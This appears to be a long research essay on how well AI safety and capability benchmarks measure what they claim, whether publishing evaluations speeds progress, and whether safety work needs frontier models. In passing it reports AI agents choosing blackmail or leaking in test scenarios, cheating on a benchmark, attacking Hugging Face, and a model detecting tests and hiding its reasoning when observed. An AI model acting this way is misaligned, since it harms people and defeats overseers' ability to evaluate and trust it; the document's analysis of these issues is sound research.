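*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. To assess construct validity, the paper checked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models similarly, and whether they do so more than benchmarks meant to measure different things. Safety benchmarks often failed the first check, since two tests of the same safety concept could rank models quite differently. Capability benchmarks often failed the second, because a reasoning test and a knowledge test could agree as closely as two reasoning tests. The second result lends some support to summarising capability in a single score, as Ren and colleagues did.

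Ren and colleagues' 2024 finding about BBQ has held up well. They found a correlation of 0.77 between capability and accuracy on the BBQ questions that include enough information to settle the answer, and criticised developers for reporting those results as a safety measure. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for recent commercial releases. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) advises policymakers to ask what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. A claim of low bias based only on BBQ accuracy would not match what was tested.

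The results for behaviour are less settled. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. LMArena is an imperfect measure of capability, and Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between its ratings and their capability score. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. It also reports that agents often recognise an action as unsafe and take it anyway, which would explain why a test of moral knowledge is a poor guide to behaviour. None of this suggests that a developer could reliably improve behaviour just by adding capability. But adamk and colleagues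 thought sycophancy scores could come to rise with capability, as truthfulness scores had, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small sample can mislead. The study tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, models judge whether a record of an agent's actions is safe. The share of safe records that a model correctly called safe correlated with MMLU scores at 0.85 across the first nine models, but at only 0.16 across 20. A measure that also gave credit for spotting unsafe records correlated with MMLU at 0.71 across the same 20 models. The benchmark's official score is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

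The larger samples also weakened a finding about misbehaviour. Across 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, and the correlation between capability and safety was −0.44. Across 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, but the data were too noisy to show whether the relationship had really changed.

### What a low correlation leaves open

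A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues say themselves. A test that assigned scores at random would have almost no correlation with capability, but it wouldn't measure safety.

HarmBench was one of their less correlated benchmarks. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) later examined the results of 81 models on 398 of its items. If a single tendency to refuse harmful requests lay behind the results, one number per model should predict fairly well which items it passes. The best predictions from one number per model had an error of 0.322. Using separate numbers for direct requests, requests embedded in longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258. Copyright accounts for 100 of the items, so a developer could raise its model's HarmBench score considerably by making it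 refuse to reproduce protected text, without making it any less willing to help with a chemical weapon.

Three other sets of refusal tests that Stewart and colleagues considered had average pass rates of 92% to 94%. If a rule required higher scores on these tests, developers would have little room to improve, and the tests can no longer distinguish between most current models.

Weak validation is common across AI benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of what they measured, or no definition at all. Slightly under half offered no evidence or argument that they measured it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reports that the same review found only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Safety benchmarks are harder to validate, as *Between Rigor and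 Reality* (2026) explains, because the right response can depend on the context, while a capability test can often rely on a single correct answer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks it reviewed reduce safety to a pass rate and ignore how severe each failure would be.

Some safety tests seem to measure something besides capability. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful tasks, with a separate jailbreak test. After they adjusted for scores on MMLU and a science benchmark, the correlation between the two tests was 0.72, although the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97. Both are meant to measure compliance with harmful requests, so their scores should correlate if they work. But AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe, and the model with the best AgentHarm score out of 18 was Llama 3.1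 8B, one of the weakest on the science benchmark. It may have scored well because it failed at the harmful tasks rather than because it refused them.

Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on the developer. After the same kind of adjustment, the developer accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking test, and more than half in the jailbreak test. The study included only a few models from each developer and can't show what caused these differences. If training methods caused them, a developer with a poor safety score could try to improve it by training its models differently, without changing their capability.

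## Does measuring capability speed it up?

Many safety tests measure capability, and developers can read the results as easily as regulators can. A published test could lead to more capable models by giving developers a target, supplying tasks and scoring to train on, or attracting investment. A precaution against one of these may not prevent another. For example, keeping the tasks secret stops developers from training on them, but investors can still read the scores.

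### SWE-bench as a target

SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software bugs. It uses bug reports that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. When the benchmark came out in October 2023, the best model solved under 2% of the problems. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that software engineers had checked for fairness. By February 2026 the best score on this set was 80.9%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the engineers had removed problems that were unfair to models.

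OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the Verified score became a standard figure in announcements of frontier models. OpenAI also tracked coding progress as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. The same benchmark could therefore help to sell a model and to judge its risks.

There is some evidence that such scores guide developers' work. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and warned that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities. The warning supports the idea that developers treat benchmarks as targets, but it doesn't show that models learned to program sooner because of SWE-bench. Developers also had a commercial reason to improve their models' programming, since customers would pay for a good coding assistant.

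A fast rise in a test's scores doesn't show that the test sped up progress either. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes Lab-Bench, a biology test released in July 2024 that OpenAI has used in its safety evaluations. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet access. Two months is too short for the test to have had much influence on how OpenAI built the model, so the score probably reflects general progress.

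### What the models had already seen

SWE-bench Verified scores were rising slowly by early 2026. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), or 16.4% of the full benchmark. For example, the tests for one problem called a function by a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84%, only slightly above the best score at the time.

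GPT-5.2 still solved 31 flawed problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case the tests required a setting that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning included the software version that introduced it. To check how common such prior knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording. OpenAI concluded that all three had seen some of the problems during training. It stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

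This shows that models were exposed to the test, but not that anyone deliberately trained them on it. The problems come from public code that many developers use as training data anyway. A model that remembers an answer gets a higher score without becoming a better programmer. OpenAI says that gains on the benchmark had come to reflect how much of it a model had seen. To that extent, the benchmark stopped measuring capability well, which is a different problem from speeding capability up.

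Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* treats this as a general pattern, in which a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. It notes that OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally mixed several standard benchmarks into GPT-4's training data. But the essay also claims that models adapt to evaluations while taking them, with no human involved. This is wrong for ordinary tests, because the developer would have to train the model on the results before it could adapt.

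Deliberate training on tasks like those in a test is more likely to build real skill. An automatically scored test can also serve as a training environment, but developers may not need the evaluators' versions. One of the main contributors to METR's time-horizon paper, writing for METR (2026), says that to avoid overstating real-world ability at all, a gradable test would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training environments, which is hard to achieve. If so, developers would gain little from most published tasks.

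Developers could still learn what to train their models on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite that supplied many of METR's longer tasks came with published descriptions of them. METR had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could have raised its model's time horizon by training it on such contests. The post doesn't claim that any developer did this to look better on METR's graph.

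### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems and supplied money and technical expertise. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns these problems and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else.

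Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the funder, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to do so. It got permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's FrontierMath score. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know an AI company was funding the work. Epoch has since said it should have been more open with them.

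None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. In a comment on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and noted that OpenAI employees had publicly called the test "strongly held out". Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But The Decoder reported that he told critics Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on problems whose solutions OpenAI didn't have.

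A company that has a test's problems and answers can promise not to train on them and still run the test as often as it likes, keeping whichever training method produces the best score. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this with FrontierMath, but the agreement Epoch described wouldn't have prevented it.

OpenAI's funding is some of the better evidence that developers want targets. The company paid for a hard test and then commissioned even harder problems, so it presumably expected to benefit, though the benefit may have been publicity as much as guidance for research.

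METR, by contrast, says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses free computing credits from them. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. These policies help keep its judgements independent, but they don't prevent a developer from aiming for a higher time horizon.

### The time-horizon graph and Moore's law

METR's best-known graph plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who wrote one of METR's test tasks, argues that the graph helps cause the progress it records. The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Gordon Moore, who ran a chip company, said in 2000 that his prediction had become "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies believed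 their rivals would keep to the schedule, so they invested enough to keep up.

On this view, the graph can speed up progress even if developers don't train on METR's tasks. It only has to convince people that progress will continue at a certain rate and that they will fall behind if they don't fund it. The essay's author suspects that developers also try to score well on the graph, but gives no evidence for this.

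The essay gives an example of an investor using the graph. In *2026: This is AGI*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital called the performance of AI agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on", and credited METR with tracking it. Sequoia extended the trend to agents that could reliably do a day of expert work by 2028 and a year of it by 2034. The essay infers that the graph has probably brought more venture money into AI. That may be true, but Sequoia invests in AI companies and had other reasons to be enthusiastic. Its article shows that the graph helped make the case, but not whether any investment depended on it.

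The timing is a problem for a strong version of the argument. In the podcast interview *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), Rein, a METR researcher, recalled that a colleague drew the first version of the graph in December 2024, using only that year's models, and that their time horizons were already doubling about every four months. METR published the graph in March 2025, so its publication can't have caused that trend. Rein attributes the trend to competing firms putting ever more resources into training. Before the graph came out, these firms had already seen for years that models improve with more computing power and data.

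Did progress speed up after publication? METR reported a roughly sixfold rise in time horizons over the following nine months. That is one doubling every 3.5 months, whereas a four-month doubling time would have produced a rise of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8 times. The difference could easily be noise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. (An unchanged trend wouldn't rule out an effect either, since progress might otherwise have slowed.)

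That uncertainty also weakens the comparison with Moore's law. A chip company can plan for a particular number of transistors and count them, but a developer that aimed for a six-hour horizon couldn't tell from a measurement this imprecise whether it had succeeded. The imprecision matters less to investors, who mostly care about the direction and rough speed of the trend.

### Why METR publishes

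METR says it publishes so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. It worries that people may see the danger from advanced AI only when it is too late to respond. Rein says METR is most concerned about AI systems taking over much of AI research, which could make progress so fast that oversight fails or one organisation gains too much power. To judge how close that is, METR needs to know how well models do software and research tasks.

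The graph has reached people outside the industry. According to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, it was the main input to the timelines in AI 2027, a forecast with an audience of millions, including the US Vice President. The post also criticizes such forecasts for spreading confidence that the evidence doesn't support. Even *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* accepts that the graph seems to inform governments effectively, and calls this the best counterargument to its position.

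Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) predates the graph and makes a fuller case for publishing. Christiano, who had helped set up METR (then called ARC Evals), accepted that better information could attract investment and help researchers make progress. But he argued that developers already know a lot about what their models can do, so publication mostly informs outsiders, including officials who might regulate the developers. He estimated that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from faster progress, and called this a "wild guess".

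Part of his argument is that faster progress now can mean slower progress later, once developers have made the easy improvements. He guessed that speeding up work on AI agents by one day now would slow later progress by half a day, and that a day later would be worth about twice as much for safety research as a day now. On those figures, the loss and gain cancel out (0.5 × 2 = 1). He was open to a later slowdown of anywhere from 0 to 0.9 days, so the effect on safety research could be a net loss or a net gain.

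He also expected agents to become about as useful as people before they seriously exploited flaws in how they were scored. That now looks wrong, given the cheating on RE-Bench and the attack on Hugging Face. But his claim that outsiders learn the most from publication doesn't depend on that prediction.

### What would show a causal effect

Scores would tend to rise after a benchmark's release even if the benchmark did nothing to speed up progress. METR says that most benchmark makers choose tasks that models can't yet do but may be able to do in a year or two. Rein also says that METR measures software tasks partly because developers focus on them. So the rise in SWE-bench scores from under 2% is roughly what one would expect from a well-chosen test in a field that developers already cared about.

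Researchers could look for a target effect by comparing skills that received a prominent benchmark at different times. If progress on each skill sped up soon after its benchmark came out, and progress on similar skills without one did not, that would be good evidence of the effect. Researchers would have to measure the skills with private tests, because otherwise memorised answers would look like progress.

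FrontierMath offers a way to check whether access to a test helps. Suppose OpenAI's model beats a rival's by 20 percentage points on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, but by only 10 points on the other 50. If the two sets are equally hard, the extra 10 points suggest that access raised the score. But a gap that size could be chance, because the smaller set has only 50 problems. Showing that access made the model better at mathematics would also require the extra lead to appear on problems outside the benchmark.

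The most useful evidence on whether capability measurements affect investment would be records of decisions. A memo showing that an investor increased a company's funding because of METR's results, or a company roadmap with a target time horizon for each quarter, would be much stronger evidence than an article that cites the results.

### What evaluators can hold back

Evaluators can measure capability without publishing the test, which limits what developers gain from it. Private test sets are the most common precaution. OpenAI recommends them, and also suggests password-protecting public tests and marking their files so that developers can filter them out of training data. However, fewer people can check a private test for mistakes. Anyone could have examined the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified, but a researcher who doubts a FrontierMath problem may not be able to see it. A private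 test can also be shared with only one developer, which gives that company an advantage and leaves the public no better informed.

Evaluators can also delay publication until the results are less useful to competitors, but the delay makes them less useful to everyone else too. If time horizons double every four months, a frontier model will have about 2.8 times the horizon shown in six-month-old results. A legislature that relied on those results would seriously underestimate what current models can do.

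A third option is to report a level of risk without the tasks or methods. In 2023 ARC Evals published an account of its tests on GPT-4 and Claude, but left out the transcripts and the details of the agents it had built. Christiano thought it should eventually release much more. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or the testers had built a poor agent. Withholding them makes it harder for developers to copy the work, but an investor can still infer from a high risk rating that the model is very capable.

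Sharing results only with governments is the most effective way to keep them from investors, but it also reduces public scrutiny the most. Journalists and independent researchers couldn't check the results, and voters couldn't tell whether officials had ignored a warning. A developer would often still know roughly what the secret report contains, because it can test its own models.

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* suggests changing what evaluators measure instead. Its author prefers tests that imply a view about how AI should develop, such as tests of how easily people can monitor a model. If developers treat published scores as targets, a good test of this kind would push them towards models that are easier to oversee, and evaluators could publish the results in full.

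## Does safety evaluation need more capable models to exist first?

AI companies have often argued that safety research depends on building more capable models. If they are right, a halt to capability research would also hold back the safety work that supporters of a halt want to make time for. The effect on evaluation depends largely on whether testers need today's best models or more capable ones that don't exist yet.

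### The companies' argument

The fullest version is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company describes the need to do safety research on frontier systems as a major reason why it exists, and offers four arguments:

- The most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, and researchers may make little progress on them without such systems.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.
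- Researchers care most about future models, so they need to know how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to produce convincing evidence of it.

Anthropic's evaluation methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and makes it more valuable to customers. People in AI safety have argued about whether RLHF was safety research. Anthropic says its later work on AI-generated evaluations and on automated searches for bad behaviour would have been impossible without RLHF.

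Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a similar view that year in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He called it a "false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, and wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But he wanted the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to rise, which requires telling the two apart well enough to compare them. Amodei (2023) told a US Senate committee that the danger of powerful AI and the solution to it are "often coupled", and that working at the frontier helped Anthropic develop safety techniques and warn about risks.

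Also in 2023, an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Neither Amodei nor Altman signed it, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. He argued that models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so working on their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He would also use the time to research models' internal workings and test models for longer, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s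 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Someone could make the bacteria comparison about every generation of models and always have a reason to wait for the next one. Amodei's version is harder to reuse because he names behaviours that the 2023 models lacked, such as cheating and carrying out cyberattacks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did both, so researchers don't need a stronger model to start studying these behaviours.

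### Today's best models or better ones

The companies' statements conflate the claim that safety researchers need access to today's best models with the claim that they need better models than anyone has built. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and researchers could carry on studying the existing ones.

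Some of Anthropic's arguments support only the claim about today's models. Researchers can learn a lot about how safety properties change with size by comparing the small and large models they already have. Constitutional AI already worked in 2023. But studying problems that arise only near human level did require models that didn't exist in 2023, and studying some of them may require models that don't exist now. Amodei's 2026 essay implies that today's models offer enough to study for at least a year or two, although he considers an outright pause infeasible and undesirable.

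A company can also have a reason to keep up with its rivals even if the industry as a whole has no safety reason to advance. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* that the company would lose most of its opportunity to contribute to safety if it ran short of computing power or missed an important change in methods. That would happen because other companies had moved ahead, so if every developer stopped at once, Anthropic would fall no further behind the frontier. Safety researchers can also get access to a frontier model without building one, as METR and AISI do when they test other organisations' models.

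Evaluators can't test a model before it exists, but a halt to developing more capable models would also remove the need to test them, because a model that doesn't exist can't hurt anyone. The halt would still prevent evaluators from finding out whether their methods work on stronger models. That would matter if development resumed, or if a developer outside the halt had continued.

A stronger version of the companies' view is that testers can't understand a model until the public uses it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that laboratory experiments aren't enough and that the company must test systems in the real world. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* gives an example of what wide use can reveal. ChatGPT gained a million users within five days, and two researchers later found that it responded absurdly when asked to repeat certain terms,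 such as answering "TheNitromeFan" with the number 128. This is a good reason to study models in use, but finding such oddities in an existing model doesn't require a more capable one.

### Theory, weaker models and time

Some critics of AI companies think that most safety work can proceed with weaker models or no model at all. *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a post on LessWrong, raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step depends on the one before, so hiring more people doesn't speed it up much. If so, time is the scarcest resource, and a more capable model to experiment on may not help much.

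Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was not writing on its behalf, takes a position between the two in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He argues that developers need to restrain capabilities because safety progress takes time, but he also expects AI systems to help a lot by doing alignment research. This is a different reason for wanting more capable models, because researchers would use them as assistants rather than study them. Halting too early would deprive safety teams of that help. However, an assistant good enough to do alignment research can probably do capability research too.

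### A survey of 521 safety contributions

In 2026, a researcher tried to settle the disagreement by surveying 521 AI safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three annual lists called the Shallow Reviews of Technical AI Safety. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored each one on how much its central result depended on frontier capabilities, using the text, the publication date, the models used and information about the most capable language model of the time. It couldn't classify 44 of them and scored the other 477 as follows.

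| Score | Meaning | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result didn't depend on experiments with AI models | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Models below the frontier were enough | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones also showed the main result | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | The main result needed a frontier model | 13 | 2.7% |

Using a frontier model wasn't enough to earn a contribution a 4. One study found that AI agents would blackmail people in fictional scenarios. It tested frontier models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, but it got a 3 because DeepSeek-R1, which the survey counts as below the frontier, also resorted to blackmail, doing so in 79% of trials in the main scenario. A paper on deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about safety rules before it answers, got a 4 because it showed the effect only in o1, a frontier model at the time.

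Dependence scores differ widely between fields. All 43 papers on theory scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the 104 papers on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Evaluations and benchmarks had the highest median score, 3, and 62.5% of the contributions in that field received that score. Research on controlling and monitoring models had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9%. Methods for catching models that try to evade supervision are hard to test on models that aren't capable enough to attempt it.

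In the survey, 2.7% of all scored work needed a frontier model, compared with 7.3% of the most cited quarter, measured by citations per year. Stronger models had improved 32.9% of all scored work and 47.9% of the most cited quarter. Of the work from frontier companies, 6.1% needed a frontier model, compared with 1.1% of other work of known origin.

These results count against the claim that safety research usually needs the best models of its day. They also weaken Amodei's view that extra time would have helped little in 2023. Of that year's contributions, 61.3% scored 1 or 2, so researchers had plenty to do without the best models. But much of that work wasn't evaluation, the field where stronger models helped most often.

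### How far to trust the survey

One person designed the survey and checked only ten of the model's scores by hand, agreeing with five. With so few papers checked, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. All five disagreements were between a 2 and a 3, and the model gave the higher score in four, so the 32.9% figure is probably too high. None of the ten papers got a 4, the score that matters most to the companies' argument, so the model's reliability there is unknown.

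The researcher also had the model rescore a random sample of 100 contributions under different instructions. It scored 5% of them a 4 under instructions that leaned towards the companies' view, and none a 4 under the standard instructions or a version that leaned the other way. So the wording has little effect on the finding that frontier dependence is rare. The choice of model could still affect it, because the same model would tend to repeat its mistakes under all three sets of instructions.

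Citations are a poor measure of importance. The 7.3% figure for highly cited work comes from seven papers. Frontier companies produced 36.3% of the contributions of known origin but 52.0% of the highly cited ones. Their papers may get more citations because the companies are famous or because readers use the models the papers describe, rather than because frontier access led to better safety research.

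The survey also can't fully show what a halt would prevent, because it compares each contribution with the frontier of its own time. One paper that scored 2 used Llama-2-7B-chat, which Meta released in 2023, to test a way of making models more robust. That model was well below the frontier when the paper came out in 2024, but it wouldn't have existed if all development had stopped in 2022. The share of work scoring 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% for the years before 2023 to 61.3% in 2023, perhaps because capable chat models had become available to study. Past capability gains may have helped safety research much more than the 2.7% suggests.

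The 2.7% could also overstate what a halt today would prevent in the short run, because researchers could still use the current frontier models. A halt would also prevent studies that need later models, but those are not in the survey because nobody has done them yet.

The survey also leaves out unpublished work inside AI companies, whose teams are the most likely to depend on unreleased models. Much of evaluation also isn't research in the survey's sense. When AISI runs an established hacking test on a new model, it may not discover a new phenomenon or method, but a regulator still needs the result and can't get it by testing an older model.

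### Predicting a skill before a model has it

Evaluators can write a test long before any model can pass it, as happened with SWE-bench. But finding the flaws in a test may take stronger models. OpenAI found many of the flaws in SWE-bench Verified only after much stronger models had stopped making quick progress on it.

Measuring a dangerous skill before any model has it would require a forecast, usually made by testing models of increasing size and extending the trend. Suppose evaluators have tested three models on a ten-step cyberattack and want to predict how a fourth will perform. Suppose also that a model's failure rate on each step halves with every tenfold increase in training compute. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the attack is the success rate for one step raised to the tenth power.

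| Training compute | Success on one step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 80% | 11% |
| 100 | 90% | 35% |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 95% | 60% |

A tester who had only the smallest model and ran the whole attack 20 times would have an 89% chance of seeing no successes. The skill would then seem to appear suddenly in larger models. A tester who measured single steps would see steady improvement and could forecast success on the whole attack fairly well.

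Small errors in the forecast for one step have large effects on the forecast for the whole attack. If the fourth model succeeded on 90% of steps, it would complete 35% of attacks, while at 98% it would complete 82%. The tester also has to know what the ten steps are. A model that found an easier route with three steps would complete the attack far more often than forecast.

Real forecasts of this kind have had mixed success. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI accurately predicted how often it would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. But on a test of judging whether a bet that turned out badly had been wise, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, whereas GPT-4 did very well.

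Broad measures have been easier to predict than particular skills. Amodei told the Senate that AI progress is predictable and depends on a few simple factors. Anthropic says much the same about overall capability, but warns that large models can change suddenly and unpredictably. The Centre for Future Generations reports that large general-purpose models mostly improve gradually, but that some skills have improved sharply, including complex arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi. Arithmetic may resemble the ten-step attack, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

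METR's time horizons allow a rough check on forecasts from one generation of models to the next. In the nine months after METR published its graph, time horizons rose somewhat faster than the earlier four-month doubling implied. The earlier trend was still a decent forecast, given how imprecise the measurements are. But a time horizon is an average over many tasks, so a regulator can't use it to predict when a model will first be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

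### Warnings that come too late

AI companies' safety policies often rely on a milder forecast, that an easier skill, called a precursor, will appear before the dangerous one. If testers find that a model lacks the precursor, the company assumes that it can safely develop the model somewhat further before testing again. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that nobody has justified this assumption. It holds only if precursors exist, testers can measure them, and the gap before the dangerous skill appears is long enough for someone to act.

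Suppose a company tests its model at 10, 40 and 160 units of effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more hardware. The dangerous skill is carrying out a whole cyberattack, and the precursor is the ability to find a security flaw. If the precursor appears at 15 units and the dangerous skill at 100, the test at 40 gives a warning in time. If the dangerous skill appears at 30 instead, the test at 10 detects neither and the test at 40 detects both. An extra test at 20 would detect the precursor in time. But if both skills appear at 30, perhaps because the model has become better at planning, no schedule of tests gives a warning.

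Better elicitation can also sharply raise a model's score without further training. Barnett and Thiergart cite a cyber benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of instances of a common type of memory flaw. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% with one attempt at each, and all of them with repeated attempts. A forecast based on the 5% result would have been badly wrong even without a larger model. AISI later found that the trend in cyber skills is steeper at larger token budgets, so two careful testers using different budgets could forecast quite different dates for the same skill.

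Barnett and Thiergart conclude that current evaluation methods, which judge a model by its observed behaviour, can't reliably forecast specific capabilities. Their examples support this, but a company can still use a rough forecast to decide whether to test more often or prepare safeguards early. Such a forecast is a weak basis for promising that the next model will be safe, so some people would halt development until evaluation improves.

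A missed forecast matters more for some risks than for others. If the developer is worried that criminals will misuse a model, it can test the finished model thoroughly and decide not to release it, provided nobody steals it first. But for the risk that the model itself will cause harm, Barnett and Thiergart warn that testing after training may come too late, because training or internal use could lead to a loss of control before then. Two of OpenAI's incidents in 2026, one during an evaluation and the other during a training run, were much less severe versions of such a loss of control.

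A model's behaviour is harder to extrapolate than its skill at programming. Christiano, for example, seems to have misjudged how soon agents would exploit flaws in their scoring, and researchers knew little about when this would happen until they had seen it. Amodei's argument for studying current models is therefore stronger for propensity evaluations than for capability tests.

More capable models can also make propensity evaluations less informative. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, detected about half the time that it was in a test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Researchers may see less of the behaviour they worry about in a weaker model that doesn't detect the test, but they can be more confident that what they see is how it normally behaves.

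## Should measurement come first, before new limits or before more capable models?

Some people who say "measure first" mean that regulators should not set limits on AI until someone has measured the risk well, while others mean that developers should not build more capable models until then.

Suppose nobody has a good test of whether a company's new model would help a novice make a pathogen. Under evidence before limits, the company may continue because the regulator hasn't shown that the model is dangerous, whereas under measurement before development, it has to stop until it can show that the danger is absent. Supporters of both views could agree to fund the test and still disagree about what the company may do until the test is ready.

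### The case for waiting to regulate

In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, saying that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these statements and similar ones, mainly to argue against them.

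Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to wait until they understand the marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. If a criminal can find the same instructions with a search engine, a limit on AI models imposes a burden and prevents little. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers at Princeton, doubt that anyone can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, since there are no past cases to calibrate against.

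Bommasani and 16 co-authors take a more limited position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies and also call for evaluation, incident reporting and a registry. This is easier to defend than a general plea to wait, because a limit that is hard to undo can lock in a bad measure. For example, if a legislature had required high scores on TruthfulQA, where scores turned out to correlate closely with capability, it would have rewarded developers for training larger models.

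The harder problem for this view is deciding when the evidence is good enough. Bommasani and colleagues propose four milestones, including a taxonomy of risks and research on the marginal risk of each. Casper and colleagues find the milestones easy to agree with but too vague to use. They note that a detailed taxonomy of AI risks already existed when the proposal was published, and ask what more it would take to meet that milestone. If regulators can't tell when a milestone has been met, waiting for it could delay new limits indefinitely.

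### How waiting can keep the evidence from arriving

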